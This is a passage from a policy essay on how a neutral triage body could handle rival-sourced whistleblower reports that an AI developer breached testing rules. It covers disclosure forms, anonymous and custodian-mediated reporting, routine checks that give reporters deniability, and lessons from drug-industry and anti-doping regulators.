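Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias as well as increase it, depending on whether advisers thought the setting called for putting clients or themselves first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are less hopeful, arguing that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose.

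Unlike B's employee, these advisers had only a few dollars at stake, faced no penalty for exaggerating and had to supply a number, which is easy to skew. The employee alleges an event that A's logs could disprove, but could still exaggerate it, for instance by turning two days of use into "weeks" or "I heard" into "I know". A form that asks for dates and sources leaves less room for this. Sah's result also suggests putting a reminder of the duty to be accurate next to the questions about interests.

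### What triage staff do with a declaration

The best evidence on trained readers comes from a randomised trial at a medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*). Some reviewers of each manuscript received the authors' declarations, and they gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, against 2.70 from those who didn't. Where the authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who were told gave higher scores, 2.96 against 2.85, though chance could explain the gap. Most remembered seeing the declarations, and reviewers strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict once they knew of it.

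The reviewers may have been right not to change their scores, since a manuscript includes methods and data that anyone can judge. A report like the employee's may contain little except the claim, so the employee's interests matter more. But the trial is a good reason not to give staff a declaration and trust them to adjust for it. John and colleagues point out that nobody had told the reviewers what to do with a declared conflict. John and colleagues suggest that editors bring in an extra reviewer or a methodologist when a conflict is serious, and a triage body could also set its responses in advance.

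Warnings may also do little to undo a first impression. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the figures they saw, and the warnings made no significant difference. Triage staff who read that A used the model for six weeks will probably start from six weeks, whatever they know about the source. They should write down which records would settle the question before they rate how convincing the allegation is.

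Staff who talk to the reporter face a social pressure too. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but worried that rejecting it would look like an accusation. A staff member might be lenient with an employee who has just admitted over the phone to owning shares in B, so a colleague should grade the evidence.

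Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should aim to resolve conflicts of interest, not just reveal them. A triage body can't take away the employee's shares, but it can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the employee's honesty.

### Objections to asking

A declaration can identify the reporter. If A learns that its accuser used to work on its testing team and now has an offer from B, the description may fit only one person. The PMCPA's rules have this weakness. The PMCPA withholds complainants' names and needs their permission to share details that might identify them, but it also tells the accused company about their interests. Calling someone a "former employee" may be safe enough at a drug company with thousands of staff, but far less safe at an AI developer where a dozen people knew about the tests.

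The questions could also put off honest insiders. An engineer at A who has innocently applied for a job at B would have to disclose the application, which A doesn't know about and which might make the triage body doubt them. Some would abandon their reports, and nobody would know how many.

A's lawyers could also use a declaration to change the subject, because an accuser's shares are easier to talk about than an access log.

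Withholding declarations from the accused by default would address much of this. A can explain its own logs without knowing who owns shares in B. A has a stronger claim to know the reporter's interests when the case rests on the reporter's word, because showing that the reporter was bribed would then be a real defence. In such cases the triage body could ask the reporter for permission to disclose the type of interest, and stop relying on the testimony if the reporter refuses. This is less open than the PMCPA's system. After a case closes, the triage body could restore some openness by stating whether the allegation was competitor-sourced, as long as that wouldn't identify anyone.

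The triage body could also hide declarations from the staff who judge the evidence. One person would read the declaration and decide what to check, and another would grade the documents without seeing it. The peer-review trial suggests that the grader would lose little without the declaration. But a grader who knows nothing about the reporter might count the employee and the friend at A as two independent witnesses, when the employee only knows what the friend said. The first person therefore has to tell the grader who heard what from whom, but leave out the shares and job offers. Both staff members would also need to declare their own interests.

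### A model declaration

The form below is for individuals. They can fill it in without giving a name, and "I'd rather not say" is an acceptable answer. The answers alone are never enough to close a report. The reporter should also declare the interests of whoever supplied the information, as far as they know them.

The questions need to be broad because, as Cain warns, people will go to some trouble to avoid the exact conditions that trigger disclosure. Companies also adapt. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on a US federal law that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. Average payments barely changed, but the companies paid more money to fewer doctors. A rival might adapt by paying an insider through a consultancy, so the form also asks about indirect payments.

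| Question | How the answer changes handling | Answer from B's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs you, and have you worked for the accused or its competitors in the past five years? | If a competitor employs the reporter, staff log the report as competitor-sourced. If the reporter used to work for the accused, staff ask what they saw first-hand and when they left. | B. Never worked for A. |
| In the past year, have you discussed a job with a competitor of the accused? | Staff ask for dates and whether the talks touched on the allegation. They look for records that the reporter didn't supply. | No, but the friend at A has an offer from B. |
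| Do you hold shares or other investments that would gain or lose if the accused had a setback? | Staff give the reporter no advance notice of decisions that could move prices. | Yes, shares in B. |
| Has anyone paid you, or offered to, directly or through someone else? | If a competitor paid, staff treat it as a second complainant and check every document against the original. | No. |
| Who is paying for your lawyer? | If a competitor is paying, staff ask whether it can direct the case, and confirm the facts with the reporter in person. | No lawyer. |
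| Who suggested this report, and who has written or edited any of it? | If the reporter's employer helped, staff treat the report as the company's and ask for a senior executive's signature. | The friend suggested it. Nobody else has seen it. |

People who mean to deceive the triage body can lie on the form too. But a hidden interest is often easier to prove than a motive for reporting, because offer letters have dates and files record who edited them. Staff who find an omission should first ask the reporter about it, since people forget old shareholdings and misread questions. If the reporter hid the interest on purpose, staff should give no weight to anything that rests only on the reporter's word, but keep any evidence they can confirm elsewhere. Someone who lied about their shares but had good reason to believe what they reported about A would probably still meet the test in recital 32,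 and the regime shouldn't let A retaliate against them. Penalties for deliberately false allegations are a separate question.

A company that submits a complaint through an employee to conceal its own role deserves less leniency. The founding agreement could treat this as a breach by the company, because companies would otherwise have little reason to sign their own complaints.

In the running case, staff would treat the employee and the friend as one source. If the friend came forward, staff would ask when B made the job offer and whether anyone at B had asked about A's tests. They would also seek A's access logs, which neither the employee nor the friend controls. If staff then learned that B's policy team had edited the report, they would give no weight to the employee's unsupported statements, because the employee had written that nobody else had seen it. Logs showing that A's staff used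 the model before the tests were finished would still establish the breach.

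## Choosing between anonymous, confidential and named reports

A reporter's answers to questions about jobs, shares and friends may reveal their identity to the triage body, so the regime has to decide who may learn it. With an anonymous report, even the body that receives it doesn't know who wrote it. With a confidential report, that body knows the author, but the accused and the public don't. With a named report, the accused also learns who is accusing them.

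Anonymity brings in people who would otherwise stay silent for fear of retaliation. The friend at Developer A could lose their job. A might later refuse to hire B's employee, and B might resent the attention. Retaliation is also hard to prove afterwards. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) reports that, in hotline records from 4,052 organisations, investigators confirmed only 16 per cent of retaliation complaints in 2025, the lowest rate for any subject.

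But staff who don't know who is accusing A can't easily judge what that person was in a position to see or stands to gain. They may also be unable to ask follow-up questions, and one rival can pose as several sources. In the earlier invented example, one report raised the chance of a breach by A from 10 to 40 per cent. Three independent reports of the same quality would raise it to 96 per cent. If one person at B wrote all three, the right figure is still about 40 per cent, but staff who see three unsigned messages may not realise this.

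### Designs between anonymous and named

A two-way anonymous inbox lets staff write back to a reporter they can't identify. The reporter files through a web page, receives login details for the case, and logs in later to answer questions that staff have posted. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the AI Office uses such an inbox, where whistleblowers can also follow their report's progress. In the case of A and B, staff could ask which model A's staff used, on what dates, and how the reporter knows.

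The inbox only works if the reporter returns to check it. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, reporters returned to 31 per cent of their anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36 per cent. Some of those who didn't return may have had no questions to answer. An inbox also doesn't stop one person from opening five cases.

Another design puts a lawyer between the reporter and the authority. The SEC lets tipsters who want a reward stay anonymous if a lawyer files for them. The tipster signs the form under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who checks the tipster's identity document, keeps the signed original and sends the SEC a copy without the name. The tipster must agree in advance that the lawyer will hand over the original if the SEC suspects a deliberate lie. The SEC also learns the name before it pays a reward.

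A lawyer can pass on questions and confirm that the reporter is a real person. But lawyers are expensive, and a rival might offer to pay for one. If B briefed two people who hired different lawyers, the lawyers might not know about each other. A private triage body also couldn't threaten reporters with a perjury charge, as the SEC can, so it would have to rely on a contract with the reporter instead.

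A third design gives the reporter's identity to a custodian, an organisation separate from the triage body. It could work as follows:

1. The reporter gives the custodian their name and proof of where they work or used to work.
2. The custodian checks the proof and issues a code. Anyone who files again gets the same code as before.
3. The triage body receives the report, the code and a few facts that the custodian has confirmed, such as "works for a competitor of the accused".
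4. Staff send questions to the code, and the custodian passes them on.
5. The custodian releases the name only under conditions that the founding agreement lists, such as the reporter's consent, a court order or an independent finding that the reporter knowingly lied.

The custodian forwards each report immediately, unlike matching systems, which hold a report until another arrives. This design makes it much harder for one person to pose as three. B could still recruit three employees to tell the same story, but staff would then see that three people from a competitor had filed and could ask each where the story came from.

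| Design | Who knows the author | Can staff ask questions? | Can staff tell if one person files twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous letter | Nobody | No | No |
| Two-way anonymous inbox | Nobody | Yes, if the reporter logs back in | No |
| Report through a lawyer | The lawyer | Yes, through the lawyer | Only if the same lawyer files both and says so |
| Identity custodian | The custodian | Yes, through the custodian | Yes |
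| Confidential report | The triage body | Yes | Yes |
| Named report | The triage body and the accused | Yes | Yes |

### The limits of confidentiality

Article 16 of the EU Whistleblower Directive forbids disclosing a reporter's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to receive or follow up reports, unless the reporter explicitly consents. This also applies to any information from which someone could deduce the identity, even indirectly. Telling A that its accuser joined the testing team in March could therefore breach Article 16, as giving the name would.

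Under Article 16, an authority may still disclose the reporter's identity if EU or national law requires it and disclosure is necessary and proportionate in an official investigation or court case, for example to protect the accused's rights of defence. The authority must first tell the reporter and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would endanger the investigation or case.

Article 6 of the directive leaves each member state to decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. If someone later identifies an anonymous reporter and retaliates against them, they have the same protection as any other reporter.

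The directive places these duties on member states, so Article 16 doesn't obviously bind the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. People who complain to the Office under their own names depend largely on its promises. The Commission promises confidentiality both on its *AI Act complaints tool* page, which covers Article 85, and on its page for complaints by downstream providers under Article 89(2). It also asks Article 85 complainants for consent before referring their complaints to a national authority.

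The accused developer's right to read the file in Article 89(2) cases weakens that promise. PPC Land notes that the documents the developer obtains may contain personal data. Other Commission departments, national authorities and outside experts may also see parts of the file. A company that complains can therefore expect its information to be better protected from the public than from the developer. Even if the Commission blacked out the company's name, a description of how its product uses the model could reveal who complained.

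Anti-doping has a similar problem and is a useful precedent because many tips about athletes could come from their competitors. The US Anti-Doping Agency's *Whistleblowing Policy* (2026) lets whistleblowers stay anonymous throughout an investigation and any disciplinary proceedings that follow. But its ban on giving a whistleblower's information to the accused doesn't apply in a civil, criminal or anti-doping case against the accused, which is when they will most want it. Anyone thinking of reporting would want to know which provision prevails.

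The exceptions are reasonable because accused companies often can't answer a charge without seeing the evidence. A triage body can reduce the conflict by using the reporter's account only to decide which records to request. If A's own access logs then prove the breach, A needs to see the logs but not the report.

### Investigating without a report

Keeping the name secret may not be enough to protect the friend at A. If the triage body requests logs only after a complaint, A can infer from the request that somebody has talked. A then has to consider only the dozen people who knew about the tests.

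Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model this problem with three players. A principal, such as a triage body, decides when to investigate. An agent, such as a developer, may break the rules. A monitor, such as an insider, sees what the agent does and can tell the principal, but has no proof.

The principal first commits to how often it will investigate after a complaint and how often without one. The agent then decides whether to break the rules and threatens to punish the monitor if an investigation begins. The monitor, who knows the investigation rates and the threat, then decides whether to complain. In the simplest version, the agent doesn't see whether the monitor complained, only whether an investigation follows.

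If only complaints trigger investigations, the agent's threat of punishment keeps the monitor silent, so no investigation begins and the agent never has to carry out the threat. The principal receives no complaints and may conclude that everyone is behaving well.

If the principal also investigates some agents when nobody has complained, the agent will sometimes have to carry out its threat against a monitor who kept quiet. Retaliating harms the agent too, since a developer that drives out a skilled engineer loses those skills and may face a lawsuit. The monitor also has less reason to keep quiet, because they might be punished anyway. The agent then needs a harsher threat to keep the monitor quiet, and at some point the threat does the agent more harm than good.

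This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 developers each employ one insider who knows about their testing, and 10 of those insiders report a breach. The triage body investigates half of the reported developers and a tenth of the others.

| | Developers | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Insider reports | 10 | 5 |
| Insider stays silent | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 14 |

A developer under investigation knows that it is one of 14 developers being investigated, and that reports led to 5 of those investigations. From its position, the probability that a report led to its own investigation is 5/14, or about 36 per cent. If the triage body investigated only after reports, the probability would be 100 per cent.

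The drawback is that the triage body ignores half the reports it receives. It could instead investigate every reported developer and a fifth of the others. That would mean 10 investigations after reports and 18 without, and an investigated developer would again put the probability that it had been reported at 36 per cent (10/28). This is because an investigation is still five times as likely after a report as without one, but the triage body would have to carry out twice as many investigations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge that a government might not want to be seen ignoring complaints, and suggest that it could consider only policies that investigate all of them.

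Whether threats work depends on the ratio between the investigation rates after a complaint and after silence. With the payoffs that Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume in one illustration, a guilty agent gains from silencing the monitor only if an investigation is more than about 9.7 times as likely after a complaint as after silence. Under their formula, the best policy is then to investigate half of complaints and about 5 per cent of silent cases. These figures depend entirely on the assumed payoffs, so an AI regime can't use them to set its own rates.

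The published version of the model, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), keeps the central conclusion that a principal who responds too readily to complaints will stop receiving them.

### When the reporter wants to cause trouble

The simplest version of the model assumes that monitors lose out when the principal investigates an honest agent, but a rival may gain, so the assumption fails for many competitor-sourced allegations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's general version drops this assumption and allows for "malicious" monitors. Deniability then protects people who file false complaints as well as honest insiders. The number of complaints can even fall while the number of breaches rises.

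One proposed method draws information from complaints that nobody can verify. The principal first lowers the ratio of the intervention rate after a complaint to the intervention rate without one, until monitors are willing to complain. It then raises both rates in proportion until complaints fall to an acceptable level. The monitors' reasons for speaking or staying silent depend only on the ratio, so any change in complaints during the second step must come from agents changing their behaviour. The size of that change gives a minimum estimate of how many agents stopped breaking the rules.

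This would work much better for thousands of public officials than for a handful of AI developers. If five developers produced two complaints one year and none the next, the drop could easily be chance. But the basic lesson about investigating without a report applies even to small groups.

Routine investigations also burden honest developers, which have to produce records and spare staff to explain them. In the model, these investigations can backfire if they make honesty less attractive without also making cheating less attractive. A routine check should therefore burden a compliant developer as little as possible.

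### Evidence that deniability helps

Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer a suggestive case from British accounting. Until 2004, the UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only after a credible complaint. It then began investigating 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of about 4 a year in 1999–2004 to about 50 a year in 2005–2011.

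A company's own auditor is well placed to notice bad accounts but risks losing a client by reporting them. Routine investigations may have protected auditors by making it harder for a company to tell whether its auditor had reported it. But accounting standards across Europe were changing at the same time, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case an anecdote with other possible explanations.

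*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence, from a randomised experiment at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. A phone survey asked 2,245 workers whether their direct supervisor had threatened or harassed them, according to VoxDev, a site about development research. One group answered directly. For another, the survey system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker said, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had complained.

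| Share of workers reporting | Direct question | Increase with random complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

Researchers can still estimate how many workers complained. If the system records a fifth of all "no" answers as "yes", and 28 per cent of the recorded answers are "yes", then about 10 per cent of workers actually answered "yes".

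In an earlier version of the paper, Boudreau and colleagues found that removing information about the worker's team didn't significantly increase reporting and made it impossible to calculate results for each team. Workers apparently cared more about being able to deny a complaint than about having one detail removed. But these workers were victims answering a survey about their supervisors, and the experiment didn't test whether deniability also encourages rivals to make false reports.

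A verification regime could run a similar survey of testing staff at every developer. The survey would suit a large company better than a team of twelve, where it would turn two or three "no" answers into complaints and make a single real one hard to pick out. The regime could use a "yes" to help decide where to send a routine check, but not as evidence of a breach.

Anti-doping shows how routine checks and tips can work together. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) tests athletes whether or not it has received a tip about them, so a test needn't reveal that someone reported the athlete. In 2021 it received nearly 400 tips, 80 of which led to a targeted test, and about 8 cases resulted from the tips and tests. USADA says targeted tests based on whistleblowers' information succeed more than ten times as often as other tests. Tips therefore remain valuable in a system that also tests people nobody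 has accused, although a urine test is much more standardized than a request for an AI developer's logs.

### Hotline data on named and anonymous reports

Organisations confirm named reports more often than anonymous ones. NAVEX, which sells hotline software, calculates each organisation's substantiation rate, the share of closed reports that investigators confirmed in whole or in part. In 2025 the median rate was 50 per cent for named reports and 34 per cent for anonymous ones. The gap has hardly changed since 2022.

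The calculation leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably end that way more often, because investigators can't always ask the reporter for more details, so the real gap may be wider. If investigators had to close a hypothetical 30 of every 100 anonymous reports for this reason, they would confirm only about 24 of the 100.

Yet the gap doesn't show that withholding a name makes a report less accurate, because how often people report anonymously depends on what they are reporting. Across all the organisations, 8 per cent of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74 per cent of privacy allegations, perhaps because privacy breaches often leave records. For harassment, which often comes down to one person's word against another's, 41 per cent of reports were anonymous and investigators confirmed 45 per cent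 of allegations.

At the median organisation, 71 per cent of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50 per cent of hotline calls, yet investigators confirmed 39 per cent of web reports and only 33 per cent of calls. If anonymity were the main cause of weak reports, investigators should have confirmed a larger share of the calls. Some people may also withhold their names because their evidence is thin, and others because it is strong enough to put them in danger.

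The number of confirmed reports matters at least as much as the confirmation rate. At the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports were anonymous. If an organisation closed 100 reports in those proportions, it would confirm about 19 anonymous reports and 22 or 23 named ones. These figures are rough, because medians from different calculations don't combine exactly. But an organisation that refused anonymous reports could lose nearly half of its confirmed cases unless the people who made those reports were willing to give their names.

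NAVEX also separates employees from third parties such as customers and suppliers, who are closer to the position of B's employee. The median share of anonymous reports was 45 per cent for third parties and 58 per cent for employees. NAVEX suggests that outsiders who depend less on the organisation for work are more willing to give their names. B's employee may therefore accept less secrecy than the friend at A would. None of these figures are specific to AI developers, and most of the reports concern ordinary workplace problems.

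### Complaints to the UK drug industry's regulator

The UK drug industry's PMCPA received 262 complaints in 2025, a total that includes complaints by rivals, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It had no way to contact the people behind 65 of the complaints.

| Source of complaint | Received | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People the PMCPA couldn't contact | 65 | 19 |
| Companies complaining about other companies | 10 | 9 |
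| Current and former staff and contractors | 14 | 2 |

The first and last rows can overlap, because a former employee may leave no contact details. "Went ahead" means the complaint reached either the panel that rules on cases or a shorter procedure for simple ones, so it doesn't show that a company broke the code. Ten of the 65 gave a name but no contact details, so being impossible to contact isn't the same as being anonymous.

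We can't attribute the 61-percentage-point difference in how often complaints go ahead to signing alone. Drug companies must meet stricter conditions than other complainants before filing, so they drop many weak complaints before the PMCPA sees them. They can also pay people to assemble evidence. Someone who left no contact details may have sent only a few lines about a clinic, and 7 of the 65 complaints didn't concern a drug company. There were also only ten inter-company complaints, so one or two more failures would have changed the rate considerably.

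The poor result for staff is worrying because they are the most likely to know what happens inside a company. But the PMCPA doesn't investigate, so an employee who saw something but couldn't copy a document is at a disadvantage whether or not they give a name.

Part of the gap probably does come from the difficulty of questioning some complainants. Among complaints that concerned drug companies, the PMCPA sent 69 per cent of those from contactable people to the accused company for a response, but only 45 per cent of the rest. Lack of evidence is one of the most common reasons for stopping a complaint at this first review, and the PMCPA gives complainants a chance to add more only if it can reach them. The difference was smaller once the company had responded, when 87 per cent of the remaining complaints from contactable people went ahead, against 73 per cent of the others. The contactable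 group includes companies that complained, though, so selection affects these figures too.

The PMCPA also found that four complainants made 29 of the complaints, eight of which came from a single complaint against eight companies. It could count these complainants because it knew who they were, but it is much harder to tell how many people wrote the 65 complaints without contact details.

### Whether more reports are a bad sign

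Heavier use of internal whistleblowing systems is linked to fewer lawsuits, though a developer might resist an easy reporting channel because it expects a flood of complaints to make it look bad. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. In their earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), an increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ, went with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent less in total settlements.

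Managers may have used the reports to fix problems before anyone sued. But well-run companies may both encourage reporting and get sued less, and CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that companies with weaker governance used their systems less. The summary gives developers some reason not to fear a busy internal channel, but it doesn't compare named with anonymous reports, so a triage body can't use it to decide how much secrecy to offer.

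### A design for the case of A and B

The best arrangement for A and B is to make companies give their names and let individuals report through an identity custodian. An anonymous inbox should stay open for people who don't trust the custodian.

If B files as a company, A should learn this at once. A company can't be fired for reporting, and the risk of exposure discourages unfounded accusations. The triage body could make an exception for a company that depends on A's model, because A could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access.

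B's employee would file through the custodian. The triage body would learn that the reporter works for a competitor and has never worked for A, but not the reporter's name. If the friend at A also filed, the custodian would confirm that the two reports came from different people, one of whom worked for A. Staff would still treat the reports as a single source until the friend described what they had seen first-hand.

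The friend needs the most protection, so the regime should also carry out routine checks. Suppose it has five members and gives each a one-in-five chance of a routine check every quarter, an average of one per quarter. If each developer also has a one-in-ten chance of being credibly reported in a quarter, and such reports always lead to a check, a developer that is checked can again put the probability that it was reported at about 36 per cent. Spread evenly over the dozen people at A who knew about the tests, that is 3 per cent each, compared with 8 per cent if only reports led to checks. A's suspicions won't be spread evenly if it hears that the friend has an offer from B, but the routine checks still let the friend plausibly deny being the source.

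These checks help only if they look the same as investigations that follow a report. If staff normally ask for a sample of old test results but ask A for the access logs of one model over six particular days, A will know that somebody has reported it. In every check, staff should therefore request the quarter's access logs and test schedules for all new models. They can then look up the six days without telling A which ones interest them. This takes more work than a narrow request, and A will reasonably want limits on who can read the logs.

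A custodian that holds reporters' names is also an attractive target for hackers and lawyers. American courts don't usually treat a client's name as privileged, so using a law firm as custodian wouldn't guarantee secrecy. The custodian should destroy copies of identity documents after checking them, store names separately from reports, and delete the names after a fixed period much shorter than the AI Office's ten years. Before taking a reporter's name, it should also tell the reporter which courts could order it to disclose that name.

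People who find this too risky could still use the anonymous inbox. If several anonymous reports told the same story, staff would treat them as possibly the work of one person, however many there were, but could still use them to decide which records to examine. An anonymous message that gives the right model and dates can be enough to find the entry in A's logs.

If the logs confirm the breach, neither the employee nor the friend needs to be identified. If the relevant logs are missing and the case depends on what the friend saw, staff would have to ask whether the friend agrees to be identified to A. If the friend refuses, staff should stop relying on the testimony and look for other records, such as computing bills or internal messages from the same days.

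## Setting up a neutral triage body

Insiders at Developer A won't write to a triage body they think A controls, and A won't willingly give its access logs to one that seems to favour Developer B. The body therefore needs funding that no single developer can withdraw and appointments that rivals can't control. It also needs recusal rules, staff who can judge technical claims, and an outsider to review the reports it dismisses.

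The UK drug industry's PMCPA shows how far competing companies can get with a body that they pay for themselves.

### Funding and appointments

The PMCPA took in about £3.06 million in 2025. The largest drug companies owe a levy of at most £48,000 a year, less than 2 per cent of that total, so no single company could do much harm by refusing to pay. If five AI developers split the cost of a triage body equally, each could remove a fifth of the body's budget by leaving. To prevent this, they could pay several years in advance into a reserve that departing members can't reclaim.

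A company might also leave to escape a case. PMCPA (2026) reports that it has sometimes failed to recover its costs when a company left during a complaint. It has proposed that companies stay liable for complaints that arrived while they were under its jurisdiction. An AI agreement should include this rule from the start, or A could leave as soon as staff asked for its logs.

More than half of the PMCPA's income, £1.64 million, came from charges on individual cases. Companies pay when they lose, so when a member of the public complains, the PMCPA collects a charge only if it finds a breach. There is little sign that this incentive has swayed its rulings. The share of cases with a breach fell from 65 per cent for complaints made in 2023 to 58 per cent for those made in 2024. But an accused developer would certainly raise the incentive as an objection, and funding the triage body through a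 fixed levy would avoid it.

Donations for a particular purpose can look bad too. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees anti-doping worldwide, set up a team to investigate whether sports bodies and national agencies follow its code. In its announcement, WADA thanked the International Olympic Committee and the Chinese government for their support. China's donation became awkward when critics accused WADA of going easy on Chinese swimmers, though it doesn't prove that China influenced anything.

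The PMCPA's weak point is how members of its Appeal Board are appointed. The board of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade association, appoints the members, who hear appeals against the PMCPA's rulings. The ABPI board consults the UK medicines regulator only about the independent members, according to PMCPA's *Information about membership of the Code of Practice Appeal Board* (2025). Members serve three years and can normally be reappointed once, so anyone who wants a second term has some reason to please the ABPI.

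The PMCPA's chief executive has more protection. Under the PMCPA's *Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority*, the chief executive reports to the ABPI's president on administration but not on case decisions. The president must also consult the Appeal Board's chair before assessing how the chief executive has run the complaints procedure.

In an industry with only five main companies, letting a trade association's board appoint the triage body's members would give each company a large say over who judges it. An outside panel, perhaps of retired judges and academics without ties to any developer, could make the appointments instead. Developers could object to a candidate and give reasons, but none would have a veto. Members would serve a single fixed term, so they would not need to please anyone to be reappointed.

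### Recusal and expertise

The PMCPA asks Appeal Board members to declare paid work in the past 12 months, meaningful shareholdings and company grants to their departments, among other interests. Members must stay out of any case involving a company they have worked for until at least three years after leaving it. Both sides learn who the members are and can object to them. A member who prefers not to describe an interest must withdraw. The chair can also remove members, even if they feel impartial, when a fair-minded observer would find their presence inappropriate.

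No current employee of any developer should decide a case. With five developers, almost anyone who works for one gains if another has to delay a model. A rule that doesn't automatically disqualify members who work for a company that sells a competing product would therefore be too lenient for AI.

The three-year rule is harder to copy. A triage body needs people who can read an access log, distinguish a finished model from an experimental version and tell whether a test was complete. Many of them will have worked for A or B recently. The PMCPA partly solves this problem by letting expert advisers attend its panel's meetings without a vote, though they must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules (PMCPA, *Code of Practice Panel*). An AI body could recruit such advisers from universities and government testing teams.

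The triage body needs a stricter conflict-of-interest rule for shares than for past jobs, because people who leave an AI developer may hold its shares for many years. Staff should sell their shares in AI developers or, if they can't, step aside from any case that could affect the price of those shares.

### Separating preparation, decision and review

At the PMCPA, a case preparation manager decides whether a complaint should proceed and assembles the papers. A panel of at least two people then rules on it. Neither the manager nor any colleague who advised them on the complaint can sit on the panel or attend its discussion. This separation matters because someone who has spent weeks building a case may find it hard to admit that it is weak.

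If the manager dismisses a complaint at the outset, the complainant can ask for an independent referee, whose decision is final. This option isn't available if the complaint belongs with another UK authority. If the manager closes the complaint after hearing from the company, the complainant can insist that the panel rule on it.

The PMCPA's August 2026 proposals would keep the referee for dismissals but let the chief executive settle smaller disputes, such as whether to merge two complaints. That seems sensible, since closing a complaint, unlike merging it with another, can permanently hide a breach. These rules give accused companies less recourse. According to PMCPA's *Pilot limitation period policy Q&A* (2026), a company can't appeal when the manager lets an old complaint through as an exception to the time limit, and has to answer it.

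The referee system has a gap because referees review a dismissal only when somebody asks. In 2025, the PMCPA dismissed 92 complaints about drug companies, and 39 of them came from people it couldn't contact, who were unlikely to hear of the decision, let alone challenge it. An AI triage body will probably receive few enough reports for a referee to check every dismissal without being asked. The referee should also come from outside the body. At the PMCPA, the chief executive and the Appeal Board's chair choose the referees, who may be former members of that board.

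The Appeal Board has an independent chair, up to eight other independent members and up to eight industry executives. Independent members must be in the majority for every case. For complaints made in 2024, accused companies appealed 35 rulings and won 18, while complainants appealed 5 and won 1. A body that relied on appeals alone to find its mistakes would therefore hear mostly from the accused.

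All these stages take time. The PMCPA needed an average of 52 weeks to complete a case from 2024. An AI developer might replace the model under complaint in that time. The PMCPA cut its open complaints from 155 to 81 during 2025, after hiring more panel members and grouping similar cases. An AI body would need enough staff to fill the separate roles from its first day.

### Keeping the reporter's identity from paying clients

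The International Testing Agency, a nonprofit foundation in Lausanne, runs anti-doping programmes for international sports federations. A federation may be embarrassed when one of its stars cheats, and its own officials may be involved. Under its *Proactive Reporting Policy* (2023), the agency manages reports independently of the federations and does not have to tell them who made a report.

Only the agency's intelligence specialists can open original reports submitted through its own platforms. Other experts at the agency see what they need for their work. When the agency passes information to a federation or another authority, it normally removes the reporter's name and any other details that could expose them. It doesn't share a report with an organisation accused in it unless the law requires it to.

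An AI triage body could adopt the same rule, so that developers pay for the service without gaining a right to reporters' names. The rule doesn't remove commercial pressure, because federations choose to use the agency and could presumably go elsewhere. The policy is also a promise, which is weaker evidence than a record of how the agency has acted when a federation demanded a name.

### The Chinese swimmers and an accused watchdog

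Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a national competition in January 2021. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, concluded that they had eaten contaminated food, probably at their hotel, and brought no cases against them. WADA could have appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport but decided not to. Several of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals.

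After the media revealed the tests in April 2024, USADA, the American anti-doping agency, became one of WADA's harshest critics. In a USADA statement, its chief executive, Travis Tygart, accused WADA of letting China "sweep 23 positive tests" under the carpet. The accusation is close to a competitor-sourced allegation because American swimmers race against Chinese ones. USADA also had relevant knowledge, since it had sent WADA tips about Chinese doping in 2020 and 2023.

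WADA's director general approached Eric Cottier, a Lausanne lawyer, to review the case. WADA asked him whether there was any sign of bias or interference in its handling of the case, and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. Cottier (2024), in *Investigation Report*, found neither bias nor interference and judged the decision reasonable. He had commissioned forensic experts from the University of Lausanne to check whether WADA's file was complete. He had also commissioned an expert on how the body processes drugs and a firm of sports lawyers.

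Cottier was less happy with how WADA worked. WADA had no minutes or numbered documents, so he had to reconstruct events from overlapping email chains. It hadn't explained its decision not to appeal in a formal document or announced the decision to anyone. Its investigations department took no part in the 2021 review, and he thought WADA should make clear when that department gets involved. He also criticised WADA for saying nothing about CHINADA's departures from the required procedure.

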